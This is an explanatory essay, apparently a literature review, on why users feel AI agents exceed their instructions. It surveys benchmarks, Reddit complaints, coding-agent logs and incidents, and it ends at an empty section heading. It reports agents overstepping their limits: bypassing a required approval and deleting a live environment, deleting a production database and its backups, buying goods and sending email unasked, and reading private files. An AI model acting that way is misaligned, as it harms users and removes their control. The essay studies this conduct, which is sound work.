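# Why users feel that AI agents act beyond their instructions, and whether visible, editable workflows restore control

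## How AI agents carry out instructions and what control over them means

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by repeatedly choosing an action, carrying it out with a tool and reading the result. A language model by itself only replies to text with text, as a chatbot does. With tools, it can search the web, edit files, send email or spend money. A web agent clicks, types and submits forms in a browser, and a computer-use agent does the same across a whole computer.

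People give AI agents tasks they would otherwise do themselves, and a recurring complaint is that the agent did more than they asked. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 44 such cases in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, drawing on forums, social media, news reports, legal and policy documents and the research literature. Some designers respond with a visible workflow, a list of the agent's steps that the user can inspect and change. Whether this gives users back control, or only the feeling of control, depends on how agents work and on what "control" means.

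### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle inside Codex, OpenAI's software agent. Other agents run much the same cycle. An ordinary program called the harness surrounds the model and carries out the actions.

1. The harness takes the user's request and puts it into a longer text, the prompt, together with standing instructions and a list of the available tools.
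2. The model reads the prompt and produces either a final message to the user or a request to use a tool, such as running a command.
3. If the model has requested a tool, the harness runs it and adds the output to the prompt.
4. The model reads the longer prompt and responds again. The cycle repeats until a response contains a message to the user and no tool request.

Planning happens inside the same cycle. Codex has a built-in tool that the model uses to write a list of steps and update it along the way. This plan becomes part of the prompt and influences what the model produces next, but Bolin's account describes no step that compares an action with the plan before the harness runs it.

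A short request can lead an agent to take many actions. In an example from Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, a user asks for the failing tests in one file to be fixed. The model runs the tests and gets three failures, reads two files, edits one, reruns the tests and reports that they pass. The user chose none of these actions. A bigger job can take dozens of tool calls, and Bolin says there could be hundreds between one user message and the reply. Anthropic's loop has no limit on rounds or spending unless a developer sets one.

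A web agent receives the results of its actions mostly as screenshots. OpenAI's *Computer use* describes a loop in which the developer's program sends the model a task, then repeatedly runs the clicks and keystrokes the model returns and sends back a new screenshot, until the model returns no more actions. Everything on the screen is therefore input to the model's next choice, including whatever the website's owner put there to sell something. OpenAI's current guide warns developers that page content can influence the model.

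### What a short instruction leaves open

In an invented example, a user types, "Book me a hotel near the conference for under $200 a night." The web agent books a non-refundable room at a suitable hotel for $178, although the same room costs $194 with free cancellation. On the payment page, it signs the user up for the hotel's loyalty scheme. It then searches the user's inbox, finds a colleague who is going to the same conference, and emails the colleague the dates of the stay. Finally, it sends the user a confirmation number and a cheerful summary.

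| Step | Did the user ask for it? |
|---|---|
| Search for hotels near the venue | Requested |
| Stay under $200 a night | Requested |
| Look up the venue and the conference dates | Implied |
| Enter the user's name and card details | Implied |
| Choose the non-refundable rate | Choosing some rate is implied; giving up the right to cancel is unrequested |
| Join the loyalty scheme | Unrequested |
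| Search the inbox for other attendees | Unrequested |
| Email the colleague | Unrequested |

*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts the gaps in an instruction by whether they concern the goal, the context or the constraints. The hotel request has a clear goal, but its context doesn't include which conference or which nights. Price is the only constraint it states, though the user may care about others.

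When instructions leave constraints unclear, agents often complete the task but break the constraints. Huang and colleagues took 48 computer tasks and rewrote each one six ways, leaving the goal, the context or the constraints either ambiguous or missing. They then tested five models in four harnesses, for a total of 20,160 runs. Unclear goals cut completion by 57.2 percentage points, so the user at least found out that something was wrong. Unclear constraints cut completion by only 2.1 points, but compliance with the constraints fell by 73.0. The graders held agents to the full set of constraints even where the instructions had left some out, so the 73-point drop shows what happens when rules aren't clearly stated, not how often agents ignore rules they can see.

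An agent can ask the user to clarify a vague instruction, but *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026), a study of agents that manage software infrastructure, reports that they tend to act instead. The worst problems arose when the user had not said exactly what to change, and agents changed the wrong thing or too many things. How often an agent asks also depends on the harness. The same model asked a question in 31.8% of runs in its maker's own harness and in 10.5% in another.

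Users also can't fix everything by writing longer instructions. *AcCoRD* (2026) points out that some preferences emerge only when the agent shows the user something relevant. Our hotel guest may have had no opinion about cancellation until seeing that it costs $16.

### Overreach and authorization

Authorization is what the user has permitted the agent to do, explicitly or by clear implication. Overreach is any action the agent takes beyond what the user authorized for the task, whether or not it does harm.

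Permission is separate from ability. Zhang and colleagues give the example of an agent that is able to delete the files in a workspace but does not have permission to do so just because it can. In older software, an administrator wrote access rules that clearly separated the two. An agent gets most of its authority from a sentence in ordinary language, which does not precisely define the limits of that authority.

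The clause about harm is also theirs, and they motivate it with a story. Emily asks an agent which messages in her inbox she could archive or delete. It gives her a list, but it has already archived several threads and deleted some emails. She checks and finds that everything it removed was junk, so she has lost nothing, but she had asked only for suggestions.

To make the idea testable, Zhang and colleagues write each task as a triple (*I*, *C*, *O*), where *I* is the instruction, *C* is the set of criteria for completing it, and *O* is the set of actions outside the authorization. A run completes the task if it meets at least one criterion in *C*, and it oversteps if it performs at least one action in *O*. The two judgments are independent, so a run can complete the task and still overstep. The hotel booking does both if *C* includes "a confirmed room near the venue under $200" and *O*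 includes "enrol the user in something" and "write to someone".

Someone has to fill in *O*, but it is not obvious who could do so for the non-refundable rate. Given the same instruction, a user whose plans never change would call choosing that rate good shopping, while a user with a sick parent would call it a reckless decision that the agent had no right to make.

Some forms of overreach are also easier to notice than others. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes overreach in data, in tools, in the scope of the objective and in time. The inbox search is overreach in data, and the loyalty scheme is overreach in scope. An agent that kept checking for lower prices the following week would have overreached in time. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) makes a simpler distinction between unrequested actions, such as phoning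 an airport, and unrequested reading, such as looking at bank activity to help with a travel budget. A user tends to find out about an unrequested email to a colleague when the colleague replies, but unrequested reading may leave no sign in the result.

### Felt control and actual control

Felt control is the extent to which users believe they can steer or stop the agent, and researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. Actual control is the extent to which users' choices change what the agent does. Establishing it requires varying those choices and observing the agent, which a questionnaire cannot do.

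A user's sense of control over the hotel booking can be greater or less than their actual control. Suppose the agent shows a list of steps before it starts, and the user deletes "join loyalty scheme". The harness adds the edited list to the prompt and does nothing else with it. Ten screens later, the payment page offers a members' price, and the model ticks the box that enrols the user in the scheme. The user felt in control throughout, even though deleting the step did not prevent the enrolment.

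Now suppose there is no list, but the bank won't release a payment without a code from the user's phone, and the mail program keeps the agent's messages in drafts until the user presses send. A user who has forgotten about both barriers sees the agent fill in the card details and feels that it is out of control, even though no payment or email can go out without the user's approval.

Some experimental evidence supports the first kind of gap. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested a new display that helped people check a web agent's answers by spelling out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster and reported more confidence in their decisions, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. The study had twelve participants, and confidence in a judgment is not quite the same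 as a feeling of control.

Trust is distinct from control because it concerns the agent, not the user's power over it. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation*, observe that trust guides how much people rely on a machine when it is too complex to understand fully, as an agent that makes hundreds of tool calls surely is. Trust is calibrated when it is high where the agent is reliable and low where it is not. Kraus et al. (2019), in *The more you know*, set a strict standard: trust should correspond exactly to a system's objective capabilities and actual performance, which rules out both relying on it where it fails and refusing it where it works. A hotel guest with calibrated trust might let the agent compare prices unsupervised but deny it access to their inbox.

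### Shneiderman, Maes and what language models changed

The argument over delegating to software is older than language models. Ben Shneiderman of the University of Maryland and Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Laboratory debated it at two conferences in 1997, and *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997) is the published record.

Shneiderman argued for direct manipulation, a term he had coined in 1982 for interfaces where people point at visible objects, see the effect at once and can reverse it. One of his demonstrations showed 1,500 films as dots on a chart, and dots disappeared as the user dragged sliders for length or year. He argued that people who can predict what a system will do feel in control of it and will take responsibility for what they do with it. In his view, talk of intelligent, autonomous agents undermines that responsibility.

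Maes answered that the Web was too large and changeable to show on a chart, and that people delegate when they have too much to do. Even if her car had a perfect interface for fixing the engine, she said, she still wouldn't fix it herself. She accepted that delegating means giving up control over details, but insisted that users "must never feel out of control". She also limited her case to tasks where a mistake, such as a poor suggestion for a web page, does little harm.

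By the end, Maes and Shneiderman held similar positions. Maes called agents a complement to direct manipulation, and Shneiderman accepted adaptive machinery "below the table" as long as the part the user sees stays predictable. But neither clearly separated feeling in control from being in control. Shneiderman based users' responsibility on their feeling of control, and Maes wanted an interface in which the user "feels in control or has control".

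That was perhaps acceptable with the software of 1997. Kasbah, an agent from Maes's lab, sold second-hand goods. In her example, the user tells it to sell a particular CD, ask $12, go no lower than $9 and finish within two months. The agent only haggles in one marketplace, and the instruction covers nearly everything it might get wrong.

Language models removed both restrictions, so the instruction can now be any sentence and the actions can be anything a browser or computer allows. OpenAI's guide still offers developers the option of having the model pick from a list of actions, but only for applications where every allowed action is already known in complete detail, which isn't possible for a request like "book me a hotel" on the open web.

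The positions from the 1997 debate are still held today. Shome, Krishnan and Das (2026), in *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, connect that debate to today's agents. They watched 31 newcomers use two commercial agents and found that participants were generally impressed, but that the agents' abilities often did not match what people expected. Shneiderman (2026), in *Control panels to clarify user intent with Large Language Models*, objects that a blank prompt window gives users little guidance, and proposes adding buttons, check boxes and sliders beside it. In 1995, Maes foresaw that agents might buy things their owners didn't want. Interviewed again three decades later by Rogers, in *AI Agents Are Here. How Much Should We Let Them Do?*, she remained optimistic about agents but called the current ones "not at all optimized for human-design issues".

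### Four explanations and a remedy

Users may feel that agents go beyond their instructions for several reasons. Perhaps agents really do overreach, and users notice. Perhaps agents act without permission, so people regret delegating even when the result is good. Users may also be unable to see which limits hold, and so cannot tell an agent with effective limits from one without them. Or handing over action may itself weaken the sense of agency, the experience of causing an action and its effects, however well the agent behaves. The proposed remedy is the editable workflow, a displayed sequence of steps that the user can change and that the agent should then follow.

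## The view that users are noticing real overreach

The simplest explanation for why users feel that agents exceed their instructions is that agents do exceed them. Complaints, logs of working sessions and published incidents show what people object to in practice. Unlike these records, benchmarks (sets of test tasks) let researchers decide beforehand what the agent may do and then count how often it does something else.

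### Complaints on Reddit

Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, collected 163,487 posts written between January 2025 and June 2026 in eight Reddit communities that discuss AI agents and coding tools. They looked for posts in which an agent went about a task in a way the user didn't expect, and excluded complaints that an agent wasn't capable of doing the task. They developed MANDATE, a taxonomy of 23 kinds of failure, from a sample of the posts. Using a language model to classify the whole collection, they identified 6,623 failures in 4,367 posts.

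Four of the categories come close to what people mean when they say an agent went beyond its instructions.

| What the user reported | Failures | Share of all 6,623 |
|---|---|---|
| The agent violated an explicit instruction | 863 | 13.0% |
| The agent departed from the agreed course, such as an approved plan | 763 | 11.5% |
| The agent expanded the scope of the task | 498 | 7.5% |
| The agent took a consequential step without asking | 276 | 4.2% |

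Together these make up 36% of the failures, but not all of them are overreach. For example, an agent that skips a test the user told it to run has disobeyed an instruction, not gone beyond it. Scope expansion and acting without asking best fit the definition of overreach, and they account for about 12%. The opposite complaint, that an agent kept asking for permission it didn't need, came up only 81 times.

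These shares measure what people complain about, not how often each problem occurs. Suppose that in 1,000 hotel bookings, an agent signs users up for an unwanted loyalty scheme ten times and sends an unwanted email twice. If both people with the email problem post about it, but only one of the ten with the loyalty scheme problem does, emails make up two-thirds of the complaints even though the loyalty scheme problem is five times as common. The complaints also leave out the 988 people whose bookings went fine.

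Mittal and colleagues used Reddit to identify kinds of failure, not to measure how common they are, and their own survey shows that Reddit would be a poor measure of that. They showed each of 73 experienced users short written scenarios of five kinds of failure and asked whether the same thing had ever happened to them. The share of participants who had experienced a failure was almost unrelated to how often it came up on Reddit. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.03, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship. For example, 13 of the 16 people who rated excessive flattery or apology had experienced it, yet it made up 1.3% of the failures on Reddit.

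The same caution applies to the trend. Over the 18 months, complaints in the group that includes violated instructions and departures from the agreed course fell from 31.43% of failures to 20.65%. Mittal and colleagues suggest that models may have become better at following instructions, leading people to hand over bigger jobs and complain about other things. Complaints about agents that ran too long or wasted resources did grow. But the shares must total 100%, so a rise in one kind of complaint lowers the share of the others even if they are as common as before.

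### Objections in developers' session logs

Logs of real work avoid some of these problems because they also include sessions in which nothing went wrong. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, studied 20,574 coding-agent sessions from 1,639 projects. A language model identified each episode in which the developer corrected the agent or pushed back, and a second pass removed those that the log didn't support. This left 16,118 episodes. Two people checked a sample of 200 and accepted 93%.

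In 38.33% of the episodes, the agent violated a constraint the developer had stated. One developer asked for a minimal change to a single database column and got a full migration workflow. Another category, self-initiated overreach, covered 10.20% of episodes, though an episode could belong to more than one category. In these episodes, the agent typically treated a question as permission to change the code, or a narrow task as permission to add things nobody had requested. Emily's agent did much the same when she asked for suggestions about her inbox.

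Given the total number of sessions, these shares work out to roughly 30 constraint violations and 8 cases of overreach per 100 sessions. The true rates could well be higher, because Tang and colleagues counted only objections that appear in the conversation and so missed developers who silently undid the agent's work. But the logs come from developers who chose to publish them, and early adopters may not work like everyone else.

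In 90.50% of all episodes, the only harm was wasted effort or lost trust. Just 11 episodes caused damage that was hard to reverse, but in most of those the agent crossed an explicit boundary, for instance by finalizing a software release without confirmation or by rewriting a project's history and deleting unsaved work. Tang and colleagues warn against taking the low figure as proof that the agents are safe. Among episodes whose ending was logged, the developer had to push back in 91.49% of cases before the agent fixed the problem.

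The trend in the logs is also more mixed than the hopeful one on Reddit. Between February 2025 and April 2026, episodes per developer message fell, and overreach made up a smaller share of episodes, but constraint violations made up a larger share. Part of the fall in episodes per message may come from a change in tools. Sessions in a command-line terminal, where developers tend to hand over larger jobs, became more common later in the period, and they had fewer episodes per message than sessions in a code editor (0.051 against 0.132). Constraint violations also made up a larger share of episodes in terminal sessions (49.49% against 32.26%), but Tang and colleagues found that this share rose within both terminal and editor sessions.

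### Permissions that last beyond the task

An agent can also overreach by using a permission that the user gave for an earlier purpose. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) sorted 695 published incidents into 12 kinds of failure. In 44 incidents, permissions or decisions had carried over from the purpose the user had in mind to other activities.

Their main example is Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. In December 2025, an engineer at Amazon's cloud business assigned Kiro to fix a bug, and the agent inherited the engineer's elevated access. Changes to live systems normally needed a second person's approval, but the engineer's access let the agent bypass that step. It decided to delete and rebuild the environment it was working in, which took a service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. The access suited the engineer's job, but nobody had decided that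 an agent fixing a bug should have it too.

A similar mismatch led to data loss at the company PocketOS. An agent in the coding tool Cursor found an access token issued for managing web domains. The token also allowed its holder to delete the production database, and the agent deleted it and its backups in about nine seconds.

The most common failure in the collection, with 261 incidents, was an agent doing more than the user thought they had delegated. A journalist asked OpenAI's web agent Operator to find cheap eggs nearby, and it bought a dozen for about $31 on his card. Another agent kept deleting a woman's email after she told it to stop. But 170 of the 261 incidents involved systems that did little on their own, such as an image generator that lightened a student's skin when she asked for a more professional headshot.

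Wang and colleagues drew on databases that record incidents because they caused harm or controversy, so their counts can't show how often permissions spread in this way. The incidents do show that it happens with commercial products, and that the person affected may have had no way to anticipate it.

### How often agents overreach in tests

Zhang and colleagues turned their 44 real cases into AuthorizationBench, a benchmark of 286 tasks in simulated apps. Each task has a list of actions outside the authorization, the set *O* described earlier. They left those actions technically possible but made sure the agent could finish the job without them. They ran four models (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3) on every task at two levels of reasoning effort in three harnesses, for a total of 6,864 runs.

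Agents performed at least one forbidden action in 19.2% of the runs. The best combination of model, effort and harness did so in 10.5% and the worst in 26.6%. In one task, the user asked for a sales target that was in the agent's workspace. Gemini 3.8 Flash searched the user's home directory instead, read a private finance file there, and ran out of steps before finishing.

Agents also overreached in 19.1% of the runs in which they completed the task, so users couldn't take success as a sign that the agent had stayed within the task. More reasoning made no difference overall (19.3% at low effort, 19.1% at high). In matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped in 17.9% of runs when the forbidden action would do direct harm and in 20.8% when it wouldn't, a difference that could be due to chance. Even harmless overreach can leave a user unhappy with a good result, which researchers call delegation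 regret.

Agents that asked the user a question before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the rest. Zhang and colleagues do not conclude that asking caused the difference. Their simulated user always replied and always knew where the boundary was, whereas a real user might be busy, vague or open to persuasion.

Coding agents can overreach in a similar way on everyday chores. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was casually asked to tidy up a folder of five files and deleted all of them. Two were junk, two belonged to the project, and one was an old file that held the only copy of the passwords for a live system.

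Qu and colleagues suspected that a benchmark understates overreach when it spells out the permitted scope, because the agent only has to match its actions against the text. To test this, they wrote 76 scenarios in two versions, identical except that one stated what the user had consented to. They ran both in Claude Code, which can also work with other companies' models.

| Model running in Claude Code | Overreach with scope stated | Overreach with the statement removed |
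|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 0.0% | 17.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3.9% | 21.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.9% | 15.8% |

The study's best-known result is a rise from 0.0% to 17.1%, or from none of the 76 scenarios to 13. That result is for Z.ai's GLM-4.6, though Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 shows nearly as large a change.

Qu and colleagues say this result is also an upper bound, because they chose the 76 scenarios by hand to isolate this one factor. They then built 500 more that varied five features at once, including the wording, the number of files and how clearly the user had drawn the boundary. With GLM-4.6, overreach occurred in 14.4% of the scenarios with no stated boundary and in 11.8% of those with an explicit one, a difference small enough to be due to chance. So stating the scope can make a great difference where it is the deciding factor, but on this evidence it doesn't reliably keep an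 agent in bounds.

### The scope inflation ratio

Both of those benchmarks test whether an agent exceeded its instructions. *OVERACT*, by Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), measures by how much, in a setting where the agent mostly reads private data. The researchers gave agents six tools in each of eight areas, such as banking, healthcare and travel, and worked out the smallest set of tools that would satisfy each request. The scope inflation ratio is the number of tools the agent called divided by the number in that minimal set.

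If a user says "check my balance" and the agent calls only the tool that returns the checking account balance, the ratio of tools called to tools needed is 1. If it also fetches recent transactions, the ratio is 2. One extra call raises the ratio less when a task needs more tools. If three are needed and the agent calls four, the ratio is 4/3, or about 1.33. In another banking example, a user asked for an update on their finances. The request needed one tool, but the agent called five, for a ratio of 5. One of those tools returns the account holder's address, phone number and part of their social security number.

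A ratio of 1 doesn't guarantee that the agent behaved well, because an agent that needs the checking balance but fetches the savings balance instead also scores 1. The researchers therefore recorded what share of the necessary tools each agent called. DeepSeek-v3 had the lowest average ratio of the seven models, 1.18, but partly because it called only 80% of the tools it needed. DeepSeek-v4-Pro had the highest, 2.39. Across all seven models, agents made about 0.7 unnecessary calls per request.

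Wording mattered more than anything else the researchers varied. They wrote precise, moderate and vague versions of each request, all with the same minimal set. The ratio was close to 1 for precise requests and about 2.7 for vague ones.

They explain this with a simple model of the agent's choice. Let *p* be the probability that a tool is necessary, *m* the cost of leaving out a necessary tool and *u* the cost of calling an unnecessary one. Leaving the tool out has an expected cost of *p* × *m*, and calling it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *u*. Calling it is the better choice whenever

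*p* > *u* / (*u* + *m*).

If calling an unnecessary tool is as bad as leaving out a necessary one, the agent should call a tool only when it is more likely than not to be necessary. If leaving one out is four times as bad, the threshold drops to 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. Hardly any tool besides the balance lookup has a 20% chance of being necessary after "check my balance", but several do after "give me an update on my finances".

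The researchers offer this as a way to organize their results, not as a proven account of what happens inside a model, but two other findings fit it. Changing the randomness of the models' output had no detectable effect on the ratio, and different models tended to call the same unnecessary tools. Both findings suggest a consistent tendency to do more rather than occasional errors.

### Who decides what the user authorized

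All these rates depend on someone's disputable judgment about what the user had permitted. For example, when a user asks for an update on their finances, *OVERACT* counts a look at the savings account as excess, though few people would consider their checking balance a full answer.

Zhang, Wan and colleagues reply that they chose a strict, literal standard so that anyone could apply it consistently. They claim to measure only what the user's words entail, not what the user would have wanted or what a company's rules would allow. They also asked people to imagine having made the request and to judge 340 of the excess calls. The judges didn't want 71.2% of them, wanted 11.8% and were neutral about the rest. The unwanted share was 93.3% for precise requests and 63.9% for vague ones. The standard is therefore least reliable for the vague requests that produce the highest ratios, although most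 of the excess calls were unwelcome even for those.

AuthorizationBench has a better answer to this objection, because its boundaries come from documented cases in which an outside source supported the judgment that the agent had gone too far. Zhang and colleagues had a person check 100 runs, and the automated judge's verdict matched that person's on 97. This suggests the judge could identify whether an agent had performed an action on the benchmark's list of overreaching actions. There is less evidence that the list itself is right, since two people reviewed only 35 of the 286 tasks, though they approved nearly all of them. The benchmark can also miss overreach, because it doesn't count objectionable actions that aren't on the list.

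In *Overeager Coding Agents*, removing the statement of scope also removes part of what told the agent which actions were off limits, so one could argue that deleting the same data is no longer clearly unauthorized. Qu and colleagues argue that a user's permission includes what a sensible reader would infer, and they included only scenarios in which a cautious agent could finish the task without doing anything on the forbidden list. Deleting the only copy of some passwords during a tidy-up seems fair to count. Other cases were less clear. Two people rechecked 50 runs from the larger set and rejected 6 of the 25 that the scoring rules had flagged. The errors were concentrated in one type of scenario, where a faulty rule could flag an agent that had done nothing wrong.

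### Pressure in the tests and differences between models

Zhang and colleagues designed all 286 tasks in AuthorizationBench to tempt the agent to exceed its authorization. In 118 of them, the temptation is malicious text that a third party has planted. They write that a user who delegates five tasks can expect the agent to exceed its authorization in one of them, but this would be true only if the user's tasks resembled those in the benchmark.

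The researchers answer that their pressures come from real cases and that the attacks don't drive the result. In 87 matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped in 23.5% of runs under ordinary pressure and in 17.6% under attack. In the ordinary cases, an urgent message sits next to the one the user asked about, the permitted route takes more steps than a forbidden shortcut, or an old instruction still seems to apply. Most inboxes contain something like this, but nobody has measured how often agents face these pressures in normal use, so the 19.2% figure can't be converted into a rate for everyday tasks. *OVERACT* applies no pressure, and its agents still did too much when the request was vague, but hardly ever when it was precise.

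The test conditions also differed from normal use because Qu and colleagues switched off the prompts that would have asked the user to approve risky steps. A user who had left the prompts on could have refused some of the actions counted in their rates.

Developers have released newer models since these tests, and these may behave differently. The results so far are mixed. DeepSeek-v4-Pro had twice the scope inflation ratio of DeepSeek-v3, and Qwen3.7-Max scored slightly higher than the two Qwen3.6 models. In the developers' session logs, by contrast, the total fell and overreach made up a shrinking share of it.

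The harness can matter more than the model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overreached in 27.7% of the larger set of scenarios when it ran in Claude Code and in 1.1% when it ran in OpenHands, another coding agent. Qu and colleagues attribute this to OpenHands stopping to ask whether it should continue, but they had turned off its confirmation setting, so the cause isn't entirely clear. Zhang and colleagues found a smaller effect: GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped in 13.5% of runs in OpenAI's harness and 18.9% in Anthropic's. A new model could therefore look restrained in one product and overeager in another. None of the three benchmarks tested agents that work through a web browser, which many people use.

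### Whether overreach is what users notice

Even a perfect benchmark would show only that agents overreach, not that users are responding to it. In these tests, an automated judge or a scoring rule detected forbidden actions that a person might have missed. The extra calls in *OVERACT* only read data, so a user would probably have seen no sign of them.

The survey by Mittal and colleagues suggests that this matters most for the worst failures. Participants rated how serious each failure was and how easy it would be to notice. Across the 23 categories, they tended to think that more serious failures would be harder to notice (the correlation between seriousness and ease of noticing was −0.61). Bypassing a security control had the highest average seriousness rating, 4.24 out of 5. If the participants are right, complaints understate the most serious overreach. But they were judging written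 scenarios, so their ratings show what people expect to miss rather than what they do miss. Participants who had experienced a failure also rated it as less serious and easier to notice than those who only thought it plausible, so fear of the unfamiliar may explain some of the pattern.

The session logs come closest to connecting the feeling of overreach with the act, because they record the request, the agent's action and the developer's objection together. They confirm that developers do catch agents overreaching, but they also show that overreach can be hard to separate from misunderstanding. Tang and colleagues found that in 39.29% of the overreach episodes, the agent had also misread what the developer wanted. When a developer asks a question and the agent rewrites their code, the agent may have ignored the limits of the request or never understood them, and the developer will probably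 be annoyed in much the same way.

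## The view that the missing piece is permission, even when the work is good

An agent that rewrites code when a developer asked a question has misunderstood the request. But people also object to agents that understood the request and did the job well. On this view, they object because the agent went ahead before they approved. Emily lost only junk, but the decision to delete it was hers to make. If this view is right, people would complain even about an agent that never made a mistake.

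*Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026) calls this kind of dissatisfaction "delegation regret", and the paper's study of students is the main evidence for it.

### Five tasks with OpenClaw

Pochampally and colleagues recruited 20 computer science undergraduates at Virginia Tech. All had used ChatGPT, but none had used OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer and can edit files, run commands and send messages. Each student gave OpenClaw five everyday tasks, using made-up documents and a test email account. After each task, the student rated the agent on seven 5-point scales and wrote what had been most confusing or risky. The table gives the average ratings on three of the scales.

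| Task | Success | Trust | Wish for the agent to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a tuition deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check which file to submit for a grade | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

The researchers designed the submission check to have the highest stakes, because a mistake could mean handing in the wrong version of a graded assignment. But students rated it much like the low-stakes tasks, with trust at 3.80 and the wish for approval at 2.40. The email, with only moderate stakes, had the lowest trust (3.10) and by far the strongest wish for approval (4.65). Both differences between the email and the submission check are statistically significant. Pochampally and colleagues conclude that high stakes alone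 don't make people want to be asked for approval. They suspect the email stood out because the student couldn't take it back and another person would read it.

All 20 students commented that OpenClaw had sent the email without letting them review it, and 18 wanted a preview. Most thought the email itself was adequate or good. One called it risky to let the agent send an unchecked email but added that "it did a good job with the information provided".

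The complaint was milder in the schedule task. OpenClaw gave students a useful schedule but also saved a file to their folder, and 8 of the 20 wrote that this surprised them.

One student had told OpenClaw to send the email as soon as it was written, but still thought the agent should have paused first. The student explained, "I could have wanted it to include or exclude some particular context." The send was not overreach, because the student had explicitly authorized it, and the written task told every student to have the agent draft and send an email. So people can feel that an agent has gone too far even when it has done exactly what they asked, and a benchmark that counts forbidden actions would not detect that feeling.

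### When an agent should act without asking

A rule from 1999 helps explain why the student objected to something they had asked for. Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* describes LookOut, a Microsoft Research program that read a user's incoming email and offered to open the calendar or fill in an appointment. LookOut estimated from the text of a message how likely the user was to want to schedule something, then had to determine whether that was likely enough to justify acting.

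Let *p* be the probability that the user wants the action. Horvitz gives each of the four possible outcomes a value *u* between 0 and 1, and compares the expected value of acting with that of holding back:

acting = *p* × *u*(act, wanted) + (1 − *p*) × *u*(act, unwanted)

holding back = *p* × *u*(hold back, wanted) + (1 − *p*) × *u*(hold back, unwanted)

The system should act when the first is greater than the second. This gives the same kind of threshold that Zhang, Wan and colleagues used for unnecessary tool calls:

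*p* > *W* / (*W* + *M*).

Here *W* is the loss from acting when the user didn't want it, *u*(hold back, unwanted) − *u*(act, unwanted), and *M* is the loss from holding back when the user did, *u*(act, wanted) − *u*(hold back, wanted). The threshold depends heavily on whether the user can undo the action. Suppose an agent has written an email to a professor and can either save it as a draft or send it. The values below are invented.

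| Outcome | Saving the draft | Sending the email |
|---|---|---|
| The agent acts, and the user wanted it to | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| The agent holds back, but the user wanted it to act | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| The agent acts, but the user didn't want it to | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| The agent holds back, as the user wanted | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In both cases, *M* is 0.10, since the user only has to click a button that the agent could have clicked. An unwanted draft is easy to delete, so *W* is 0.05 and the threshold is 0.05/0.15, or about 33%. An unwanted email to a professor can't be taken back, so *W* is 0.90 and the threshold is 0.90/1.00, or 90%.

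A user who tells an agent to send an email almost certainly wants some email sent, but they may not want this one sent, because they haven't read it yet. If there is a one in five chance that they would change something, *p* is 80%, which is high enough for saving the draft but not for sending it. The same reasoning explains why students were relaxed about the submission check. OpenClaw only told them which file to submit, so they could check the advice first and easily ignore it if it was bad.

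Horvitz also considers a third option, asking the user. If the user wanted the action, asking is a little worse than acting because it interrupts them, but if they didn't, asking is usually much better. Suppose asking is worth 0.97 when the user wants the action and 0.95 when they don't. For the email, the agent should hold back if *p* is below about 42%, send if it is above about 97%, and ask in between. For the draft, asking is never the best choice. An agent that followed this rule would ask about few of its actions, but it would nearly always ask before sending an email that the user hadn't seen.

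The rule leaves open whether people want to be asked because the agent may be wrong about what they want, or because they think the decision is theirs. In the first case, better guesses would solve the problem, and an agent that was 99% sure could send the email without asking. In the second, the agent should ask however sure it is, because acting unasked is worse even when it guesses right. Pochampally and colleagues favor the second interpretation and write that users want to keep final authority. But the student who had asked for the email to go out gave the first kind of reason, saying that it might have needed changes.

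### Bad output, surprise and regret

Pochampally and colleagues distinguish delegation regret from two older ideas. A trust violation is the loss of trust that follows when a system produces something wrong or harmful. Automation surprise comes from research on airline cockpits. *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998) describes crews whose autopilot did something they didn't expect, or failed to do something they did expect. Pilots recounting such incidents asked questions like "What is it doing now?" and "How did I get into this mode?" They usually discovered the misunderstanding from the aircraft's behavior rather than from their displays, for instance when the plane flew past the point where it should have begun its descent.

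The email to the professor could go wrong in any of these ways. If OpenClaw gets the name of the course wrong, the student has reason to trust it less. It is automation surprise if the student thinks OpenClaw is still drafting and learns from the professor's reply that it has sent the email. It is delegation regret if the student knows OpenClaw sent the email and thinks it is a good one, but still wishes they had seen it first. Better writing would prevent the first problem, and a clearer display would prevent the second. To prevent the third, the student needs a chance to say no before the email goes out.

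These are harder to keep apart in the students' answers. Woods and Sarter found that automation surprises are most likely when a system acts without an immediately preceding instruction, its users don't fully understand how it works, and it gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next. The unannounced schedule file fits this description well. One student complained that OpenClaw "failed to mention" the file, and Pochampally and colleagues attribute the discomfort to this silence, not to the file. They count it as delegation regret, but it looks more like automation surprise, and a sentence about the file in OpenClaw's reply might have prevented it.

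Even the email may have surprised some students. Students rated how well they had understood, before the agent acted, what it would do, and the email had the lowest average of the five tasks (3.20, against 4.00 for finding the deadline). With only 20 students, though, the differences between tasks could be due to chance.

### What the email study leaves open

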